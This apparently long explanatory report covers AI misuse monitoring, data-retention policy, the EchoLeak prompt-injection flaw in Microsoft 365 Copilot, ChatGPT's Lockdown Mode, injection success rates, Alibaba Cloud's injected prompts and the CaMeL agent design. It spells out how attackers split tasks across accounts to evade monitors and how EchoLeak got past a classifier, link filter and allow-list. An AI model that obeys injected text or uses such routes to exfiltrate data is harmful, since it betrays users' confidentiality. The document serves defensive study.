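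Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that this approach has a limit. Three accounts that each ask one harmless question might belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers elsewhere. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, even a perfect monitor has to treat them the same way, so it can stop the attacker only by also blocking the strangers. If attackers can keep trying, no monitor that relies on these records alone can both stop them reliably and spare nearly all ordinary users.

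The proof is consistent with the results of Brown and colleagues because the two cover different cases. In Brown and colleagues' work, the attacks left related traces in traffic that was mostly about other things. Sun and colleagues considered a harder case, in which honest users ask for exactly the same pieces as the attacker. Both cases probably occur in practice, since few people ask for help with an obscure attack tool but many ask how to list the computers on a network. To get past the limit, a provider must either use evidence from outside the requests, such as verified accounts, or make new accounts expensive.

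### Harmless answers that add up

Even if a provider knew exactly which requests came from one person, it would still have to decide how much that person may learn. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by how far a set of answers helps someone answer a forbidden question. If the person gave the correct answer a probability of p₀ beforehand and p₁ afterwards, then

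leak = p₁ × log(p₁/p₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise in probability from 10% to 90% is a leak of 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it is a leak of only 0.02 because the person still has almost no idea of the answer. The leak can become large even if no single reply is forbidden.

A provider could try to limit the total leak by capping the expected leak from each reply at a small amount ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leak from k replies is then at most kε, plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. If that term is zero, the expected leak from 50 replies capped at 0.01 each is at most 0.5.

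They also describe a simple mechanism that keeps to the limit. It gives the real answer with probability

t = ε / (largest expected leak from any single reply),

or always if this comes to more than 1, and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. If the most revealing reply would leak 0.1 and the limit is 0.01, then t is 10%. An honest user gets a real answer one time in ten as well, so the mechanism destroys 90% of the model's usefulness wherever the provider applies it.

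No company would sell such a service, and a less crude mechanism could be more useful. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper bound on usefulness for every mechanism that limits leaks in this way. The bound is most restrictive when an honest user wants to know nearly the same thing as an attacker. A limit on weapons knowledge will affect a vaccine researcher, however well the provider designs it, though it need not affect someone planning a holiday.

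The theory covers what people learn from a model's answers. In the 2025 campaign, Claude also acted on other organisations' computers. Actions like these give a provider more to check. It can't tell what someone will do with a chemistry lesson, but it may be able to find out who owns a system before an agent enters it.

### Thirty days of records

A monitor can compare today's requests with last week's only if the earlier ones were stored. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that the rule also applied on other companies' cloud platforms, overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and had no opt-out. Anthropic said it wouldn't train models on the records, would log every time a person looked at them, and would delete them after 30 days in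 almost all cases.

The policy was awkward for banks, hospitals and law firms, which have their own duties of confidentiality. Stored prompts may contain a client's legal strategy or a patient's history, which thieves or courts may want. Forrester also warned that records kept for safety could become visible to the government. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said the policy posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt it, but was essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

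The misuse cases give this argument some support. Anthropic needed ten days to trace the 2025 campaign, and tracing it would have been very difficult if the company had deleted each conversation immediately. The criminals used the stolen API key for about three weeks, so a 30-day record could have covered the whole period and shown how the account's behaviour changed. Neither case establishes that 30 days is the right length, and Anthropic hasn't published how many attacks it would miss if it kept records for less time.

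In August, OpenAI announced that it was testing a different approach, Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions without giving OpenAI access to the prompts or answers. The records stay on the customer's systems, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. Axios reports that the system is for eligible business and API customers, so it doesn't change how OpenAI handles consumer accounts.

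Anthropic announced a similar design less than three months after Fable 5's release. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a business keep the records in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of activity and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day data retention is still the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but eligible businesses can use these models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* presented this exception as the end of the policy. Real-time classifiers still check the traffic of businesses with zero retention, but without stored records Anthropic loses much of its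 ability to connect one request with another.

Customer-held records should work well when the customer is the victim, because a bank warned about a stolen key has good reason to act. They work less well if the attacker is the customer or the employee who reviews the warnings. It is also harder to compare customers when each controls its own records, and the monitor that Brown and colleagues built depends on that comparison. Anthropic hasn't explained whether its software will be able to make it.

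### Several providers

Anthropic acknowledged in its account of the 2025 campaign that it could see only the use of Claude. If an attacker divides a task between two companies' models, each company sees only part of the task and cannot tell that the rest exists.

A shared store of everyone's conversations would let a monitor connect the halves of a split task, but it would raise far greater privacy concerns than one company's 30 days of records, which were already contentious. Companies can more easily share what they learn from an investigation. The technical traces that Anthropic published in September 2026 let other providers search their own records for the same attackers, which they could not do with its 2025 report.

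Such sharing is mostly voluntary, and a company that discloses misuse attracts headlines about its own model. Martin quotes David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warning that companies will stop publishing these findings unless others encourage or require it. Even if every provider cooperated fully, none would have a record of the parts of a campaign that an attacker runs on a downloaded open-weight model.

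## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and messages. Through a flaw called EchoLeak, an attacker could steal this material by sending a single email that led Copilot to disclose it, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. The attacker didn't need access to Copilot, whereas the spies in the 2025 campaign used Claude through accounts that Anthropic could watch and ban.

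### Discovery, severity and repair

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May. The flaw became public on 11 June under the number CVE-2025-32711. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix the flaw for everyone at once without customers installing anything.

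GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists two CVSS severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores include the same ratings for ease of exploitation. Microsoft's is higher only because it includes the possibilities that the harm could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might alter some data, which the US score leaves out.

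No data is known to have been stolen. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access sensitive user data, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation three days after the disclosure. This conclusion depends heavily on Microsoft's own records. Victims would have had little to report, because the leak would have looked like a broken link or image.

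Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, although the email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email to answer it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. Each of those products combined access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way for data to get out. Copilot had all three by design, because an office assistant needs to read private files and incoming mail to be useful.

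### Four boundaries and what they assumed

Copilot had several defences to keep a stranger's email from exposing an employee's files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the order in which those defences failed.

The email first had to pass a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot. Microsoft's design relied on such instructions looking different from ordinary business mail. Aim Labs worded its email like ordinary business mail, and the classifier let it through.

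Copilot should next have separated outside mail from internal files, but it put both into the same block of text for the model. This design assumed that the model would treat retrieved text as information and take instructions only from the employee. Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so an outsider whose email steered the model gained the employee's access. Aim Labs calls this a "scope violation".

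The attack then needed Copilot to send the data out. A web address can carry information to whoever runs the site, so Microsoft filtered links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. The filter had to recognise every form a link can take, but it missed one. The employee did not have to click anything, because the program displaying the answer loaded some content automatically.

Finally, that program could load content only from a list of trusted sites. This protection relied on requests ending at those sites, but one of Microsoft's own services on the list could forward them, along with the data, to other sites.

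EchoLeak was a failure of fixed rules (the link filter and the list of trusted sites) as well as AI judgement. It worked even though Copilot couldn't send email by itself, a restriction consistent with least privilege for an assistant that reads mail. The restriction didn't prevent the leak because displaying an answer could also send data. A company that lists the ways an agent can send data therefore has to include everything that its software fetches on the agent's behalf.

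The attack needed a gap in all four places, but some gaps mattered more than others. If Copilot had kept outside mail separate from internal files, or if the filter had caught the link, this email would have failed completely. If the list of trusted sites had been the only defence to hold, the answer would still have contained a link for the employee to click.

Reddy and Gujral recommend repairs at every boundary, including labels showing where each piece of text came from and access rules based on those labels. They report that Microsoft now strips some links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly lets organisations stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. That restores the second boundary but makes Copilot less useful for some jobs. An accountant who works mainly with internal spreadsheets would hardly notice, while a salesperson whose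 customers are all outside the company would lose most of what makes Copilot useful.

### Why planted instructions are hard to detect

A jailbreak usually produces an answer that is dangerous regardless of who receives it, so an output classifier can look for dangerous content. But a stranger trying to steal data can plant a request such as "Send me the latest project figures", which would be routine from a manager. To tell the two apart, a classifier needs information about who wrote the text, what the user asked for and where the figures would go.

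Forbidding outside text from influencing the assistant would defeat the purpose of reading it. If a customer's email moves a meeting to Thursday, Copilot should change its answer about the employee's week. Microsoft (2025) therefore treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. The company describes reliable, guaranteed detection of injections as an open research problem.

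Office mail also contains many legitimate instructions. A classifier has to let these through while blocking every attack, because an attacker needs only one email to get past it. Suppose a hypothetical company has 10,000 employees who each receive 50 outside emails a day. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of those emails would hide 500 harmless ones from Copilot every day. Copilot's answers would then leave out information such as a customer's order or a changed deadline, and employees might not notice.

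Microsoft says that Prompt Shields, its classifier for injected instructions, raises fewer false alarms because it uses the context of a prompt. Microsoft's researchers have also built TaskTracker, which reads the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probes do, for signs that outside text has diverted the model from its task. These activations are a more promising signal than wording, since a polite email and a crude one should both leave a trace if they change what the model is doing. But TaskTracker has to distinguish a hijacked task from one that changed for a good reason, like the customer's new meeting time.

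### Lowering the odds and closing the route

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft published an account of its defences. It distinguishes probabilistic measures, which make a successful attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack can't succeed even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

Microsoft's main probabilistic measures are Prompt Shields and Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. The simplest version of Spotlighting puts a random marker before and after the outside text and tells the model not to obey anything in between. Another repeats a special character throughout the text, so that the mark appears at every word. The third converts the text into a code that the model can read but looks nothing like the user's instructions. Microsoft notes that the versions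 differ in how well they work, how easy they are to add and how much they disturb the task. All three still rely on the model to follow the instruction about the marks.

The deterministic measures limit what the model can reach and where data can go. An organisation can label sensitive files so that Copilot doesn't summarise them, and a planted instruction can't extract a file that Copilot never reads. Microsoft also blocks known ways to send data out, such as certain untrusted links. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that images in an answer could be used to leak data, Microsoft blocked the technique and says it also looked for variants.

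The difference shows up when an attacker sends the same email to many people. For one recipient, the chance of a leak is

P(leak) = P(classifier misses) × P(model obeys, given a miss) × P(route open, given both).

Suppose, with made-up rates, that the classifier misses 10% of malicious emails and the model follows the instructions in 5% of those it receives. If there is an open route for sending data out, each email has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak, or five leaks on average from 1,000 recipients. Halving either rate would still leave an average of 2.5 leaks, while closing the route would prevent them all. In practice the recipients would not be independent, because an email that works against one copy of the assistant will often work against many others.

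However, a deterministic block closes only the routes that engineers have identified. Microsoft already had rules against outside links and untrusted sites when Aim Labs found a way around both. Such a block is still easier to reason about than a classifier, because engineers can list the routes out of a system and test each one, but they can't list every sentence that might manipulate a model.

Where Microsoft can't block a harmful outcome well enough, it asks the user for approval. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. This prevents emails from being sent without consent, but users can still approve drafts without reading them, and those who do read them are slowed down. Asking for approval would not have helped against EchoLeak, because people don't expect to give permission for an answer to appear on the screen.

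In its guidance for developers, Microsoft takes the assume-breach approach, advising organisations to treat indirect prompt injection as inevitable and to design systems that contain it. Some researchers go further and design systems, such as CaMeL, that separate instructions from data.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a much broader block for users willing to give up features. It switches off many of the features that contain dangerous routes, whereas Microsoft tries to close those routes while keeping Copilot's features. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for business, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

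When ChatGPT opens a web page, it normally sends a request to the site's owner, and a planted instruction could get the model to include private data in that request. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The user gets older pages and sometimes none. The mode also disables deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files and restricts images in answers. Lockdown Mode would probably have stopped an equivalent of EchoLeak, which depended on an answer loading something from outside.

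The protection covers the last step of a data theft. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that instructions planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. A lawyer who uploads the other side's contract might keep the client's secrets but still get a misleading summary. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that data won't leak, because it could still get out through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

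Apps are the largest gap in Lockdown Mode's protection in managed workplaces, because the mode doesn't switch off every app and the administrator decides which ones stay. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. OpenAI rates even a trustworthy app as risky if it can write something that outsiders might see. For instance, a harmless-looking note on a public page can carry data as well as an email can. The mode also leaves network access in Codex unchanged. Users with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which is convenient but removes the protection when they want a blocked feature.

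OpenAI recommends Lockdown Mode for people who handle sensitive data and said at launch that most users don't need it. For everyone else, OpenAI labels certain features "Elevated Risk", including network access for Codex. Users must then decide whether to use those features, though they are poorly placed to estimate the risk. It would be sensible to keep Lockdown Mode on for chats that contain confidential material and do ordinary web research in separate chats with it off.

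### Success rates in 2026

Recent models resist known injections much better than earlier models did. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. Gray Swan tested the model with 1,804 attacks that had worked in its public competitions, in 37 scenarios where success meant serious harm, such as stolen data or an unintended payment. An attacker succeeded in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others. OpenAI's figure of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra is also for 15 attempts.

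Older figures show that success rates rise sharply with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a different Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on that late-2025 model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Comparing companies is also difficult because, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, OpenAI's April 2026 safety document for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and other apps.

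The low rates for Fable 5.1 come from a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by practising on earlier Claude models. The added safeguards in the table are probes that inspect tool output before the model acts on it. The browser test reused attacks written against an older model, and its safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

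| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, without and with added safeguards | Scenarios broken, without and with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26%, 2.05% | 31 of 40, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 12.80% | 38 of 40, 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer, Shade attacker | 200 | 0.07%, 0.07% | 2 of 14, 2 of 14 |
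| Browsing, reused attacks | 10 | 2.64%, 0% | 10 of 110, 0 of 110 |

Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But they protected only two more scenarios out of 40, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs just one to work. The probes would help much more against someone who can try only once or twice.

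Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios, and real attackers rarely know their target so well or get so many attempts unnoticed. That objection is fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a mass-market assistant, which an attacker can study on their own account before targeting another user's.

The test also exposed a conflict between two safeguards. In the stronger coding test, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier diverted about 64% of the requests to its fallback, the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Falling back to a less capable model is reasonable when the danger is what the user might learn, but the older model can be the weaker choice when the danger is that someone else deceives the model. VentureBeat reports that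 in a browser test in May, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

These results don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune on its own. The classifier may have diverted the requests that were harder to resist, and the attacker had trained on earlier models. On the public-competition attacks, the fallback made no real difference. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. One repair would be to stop an agent's task, or continue it without access to private data, when a request triggers the fallback.

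### Injection by a cloud provider

Researchers still find new ways to plant instructions. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Like EchoLeak, those attacks were demonstrations, but in December 2026 a large company admitted to sending such instructions itself.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for sensitive data from their host computers and for the agents' own operating instructions. The company described the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures and said it would stop sending them. Its admission confirms that it sent the prompts, but not how many agents complied or what they disclosed.

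The case has the same basic pattern as EchoLeak, in which an outsider uses text to request a user's private data from an agent. Copilot's defences were meant for a stranger with criminal intentions, while Alibaba Cloud is an established business that gave a security reason for its requests. A customer who put such a provider on a list of trusted sources would have removed the check that might have caught those requests. Marking text as untrusted works better here if the mark depends on whether the user wrote the text, not on the author's reputation.

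## CaMeL, an agent design that assumes the model will be deceived

Most defences against indirect prompt injection try to stop the model from obeying planted text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), assumes that planted text will sometimes deceive the model, so it uses ordinary software to control what the agent may do. It has stopped nearly every attack in a widely used test, but agents built this way fail at many ordinary tasks.

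### Data and instructions in the same text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a short December 2025 article by David C, published by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues for assuming that the model will be deceived. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form on a website and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

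A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Developers can train the model to ignore such text, or mark the CV as data, but neither creates a firm boundary inside the model. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

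Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. They can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do and to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

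This is an unproven prediction about current models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, makes the same conjecture but leaves open whether someone could build a practical model that provably keeps instructions and data apart.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains both designs. In the Dual LLM pattern, a planning model receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never receives the contents of emails, files or web pages. A separate reading model handles those and can't use any tools. If the planning model needs a date from an email, the reading model finds it and the system stores it under a name. The planning model then refers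 to the date by that name without seeing it.

In CaMeL, the planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI in it, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It also labels every value with its origin and its permitted readers. A value made from several others keeps all their origins, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For a value z made from x and y,

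origins(z) = origins(x) ∪ origins(y), and readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A summary of both a confidential memo and a public web page is therefore as confidential as the memo and as untrustworthy as the web page.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the labels and allows or denies the call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a policy that lets the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source, such as the user.

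According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the fixed plan guarantees that outside text can't add a step, though it can influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes. The policies deal with the remaining danger, which is that a legitimate step may use a value the attacker has chosen.

The split could also improve privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a small reading model could run on the user's computer. The company that hosts the planning model would then never receive the user's emails.

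### A document for Bob

The CaMeL paper illustrates the design with a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker could plant text in the notes that makes the model that reads them return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

| Step in the plan | Performed by | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
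| Find the notes | File tool | Notes with planted text | Untrusted origin |
| Extract Bob's address | Reading model | The attacker's address | Untrusted, because it comes from the notes |
| Extract the document's name | Reading model | The correct name | Untrusted, because it comes from the notes |
| Fetch the document | File tool | The document | Readable by the user and Bob |
| Send it to the address | Email tool, after a policy check | Blocked | – |

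A policy for sending email might require that the user has already approved the recipient and that the recipient is allowed to read the attachment. The attacker's address fails both conditions, so the agent does not send the document, even though the reading model was completely deceived. The attack would have worked under the Dual LLM pattern alone, because the agent would have followed the plan and sent the document to the address in the notes.

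The policy can't verify that an address is Bob's. Even if nobody had tampered with the notes, his real address would carry the same untrusted label. The email would go out if Bob was already an approved contact, but otherwise the interpreter would have to stop or ask the user. The planted text could also have changed the document's name, and Bob would then receive the wrong file if he was allowed to read it.

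The same kind of check would limit an attack like EchoLeak if the system treated loading an outside image as sending data.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a set of 97 ordinary tasks for an agent in a simulated bank, office, travel service and Slack workspace. Testers plant instructions to see whether the agent follows them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results for OpenAI's GPT-4o with its own test of the same model without a defence.

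| Agent | Tasks solved, no attack | Tasks solved under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

In ordinary use, with no attack, the agent with CaMeL solved about a third fewer tasks than the undefended agent. Under attack it solved slightly more, because planted instructions often diverted the undefended agent from its tasks. The comparison is rough, since Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the published CaMeL results.

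In other researchers' tests, CaMeL solved a smaller share of tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that in an adapted test CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but solved only 29 of the 97 tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL with GPT-4.1 solved 37.0% of tasks under attack, and that 0.4% of attacks succeeded, all of them in the travel tests. The models and set-ups differed, and the policies may have too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL solved.

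Nikolaou and colleagues' results help explain the failures. They ran CaMeL and their own extension of it, CaMeLoT, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL solved 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, neither system's plan did what the user wanted, and a better planning model would probably reduce that number. In another 17, both systems' policies blocked the agent. A better planner could avoid some of these blocks, but many would remain if the tasks themselves required actions that the policies forbid.

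CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. Its developers report about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. With a smaller model, *AgentSys* (2026) measured 6.09 million tokens for CaMeL on AgentDojo, compared with 2.37 million and 2.60 million for two other systems that restrict an agent from outside the model.

The increase can be much larger for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. On 17 computer-use tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports 1.6 times as many input tokens but about 35 times as many output tokens, because the planning model has to write instructions in advance for every screen the agent might encounter. The count for CaMeL covers up to five attempts at each task, which may explain part of the increase.

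### Policies, approvals and false content

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies, and AgentDojo's four small simulated settings needed 28 of them for the tools that change something. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect a large organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. An agent's work also changes with every request, so a rule that suits one task may be wrong for the next. A company could have a model write a policy for each task, but it would then be trusting a model again, and it could not prove that the policy matches what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on the word "sensitive", which no formal language defines.

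Labels can also become too broad to be useful. If an agent combines 50 emails from 50 people into one report, the report is labeled with all of their origins, and perhaps only the user is allowed to read it. A strict policy would then block nearly everything the agent tried to do with the report.

A system can make exceptions by asking the user. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "endorsement" for letting less trusted data influence a protected decision, as when the user approves Bob's new address. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that frequent requests cause fatigue. If an agent asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user would approve harmless requests for about 11 months, on average, before seeing a malicious one. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

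Approvals are still safer in a system like CaMeL than in an ordinary agent. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that such systems can show the user a narrow choice instead of an attacker's raw text. A person can judge "send this file to this address?" more easily than a long email thread that might contain planted instructions. Tallam and Miller suggest skipping approval for low-risk actions, such as listing calendar events, and requiring several forms of proof before a wire transfer.

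Some tasks don't fit a fixed plan. If a user says "do what the client asks in her latest email", the planning model can't write the plan, because it isn't allowed to read the email. It could prepare branches for likely requests, such as sending an invoice or proposing a meeting, but not for an unexpected one. An agent that learns to use a new service from its online instructions has the same problem. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most defences can't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads.

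CaMeL also doesn't check whether anything is true. In the recruiter's case, hidden text in a CV can still make the reading model return a high score. If the plan is to invite everyone who scores above eight, the candidate gets an interview even though the plan hasn't changed. A policy could forbid invitations that depend on a CV's contents, but then the agent couldn't do the job. Planted text can also put a false figure into a summary, or an instruction that the user then follows.

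### Simpler rules on the same premise

A developer can apply the same premise without building an interpreter. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, as Copilot did when it was exposed to EchoLeak. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

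- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, because an agent that deletes files on a stranger's instructions does harm without sending anything. If a task needs all three, Meta wants the agent's actions to be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

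A developer could make an email assistant follow the rule by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from real private data, or having a person check each message before it is sent. The properties can also change during a session. For example, an agent might search the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The Rule of Two is much easier to apply than CaMeL, but cruder. Once an agent with private data has read one email from a stranger, it can't send anything unsupervised for the rest of the session. CaMeL labels individual values, so an agent using it could still send the user's own words to a known colleague. Meta says its rule doesn't cover some risks, including spam and the agent's own mistakes, and can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

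David C recommends another simple rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't open the user's files, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend building narrower agents, in which untrusted text can't trigger harmful actions, and describe six ways to build them.

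| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | Change what a call contains, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
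| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Change a value, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change a value, unless a policy blocks its use |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen from the prompt |

A customer-service chatbot that only looks up orders and links to settings pages could use the action selector, without needing policies about where each value came from. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it does not protect against instructions hidden in website text that users sometimes paste in without noticing them. Context minimisation does protect against these instructions.

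### The successors of 2026

Several newer systems are designed to recover some of the usefulness that CaMeL gives up. SecureClaw keeps the usual cycle in which an agent acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. It solved 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison, and let four of the 629 attacks through.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, a system that also lets the agent keep planning after it has read outside text. ELBA checks each program the agent writes before running it. A part of the agent that reads untrusted text can still use tools, but only with the privileges of the text's source, much as David C recommends. With policies on, ELBA completed roughly twice as many of the Slack tasks as CaMeL.

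*APPA* (2026) describes an agent that can recover when a policy blocks it. For example, it can examine untrusted data in a separate, confined branch, so the data doesn't restrict everything the agent does afterwards. The agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks, depending on the test, with no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. The tests did not include AgentDojo, so these figures can't be compared directly with CaMeL's.

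*CapLite* (2026) reduces the cost for small models. In tests on 15 models, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, while CapLite let through none. CapLite solved the same share of tasks as CaMeL and cost 5.5 times less. Progent, a more permissive system, solved 40.6% of tasks under attack, compared with about 29% for CapLite, but let through 676 attacks.

Garby and colleagues strengthened CaMeL's guarantee after finding gaps in how it tracks secrets. For example, it can miss cases where a secret affects what a program leaves undone. They built an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that its labels follow the data correctly. An agent running on it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and solved about as many tasks as CaMeL does without its security policies.

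CaMeL's guarantee also breaks down when several agents work together. One agent may correctly treat text as untrusted but then pass it to another as part of that agent's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and none with the new design. The new design made the agents less useful, but only modestly so with the strongest models.

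CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, so they also can't easily enforce rules about what must happen later, such as a security team's requirement that every incident ticket an agent opens be resolved or passed on. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan against such rules before the agent acts, and has the planning model generate a new one if the plan breaks any of them. This saves the computation that CaMeL would use before reaching a forbidden step.

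### The case for trained resistance

Opponents of this approach argue that trained resistance and classifiers already stop most attacks, and that restrictions outside the model make agents less useful. The evidence for this view has grown. When Zhou and colleagues tried AgentDojo's 105 Slack attacks on four recent models, every model resisted all of them, even without policies.

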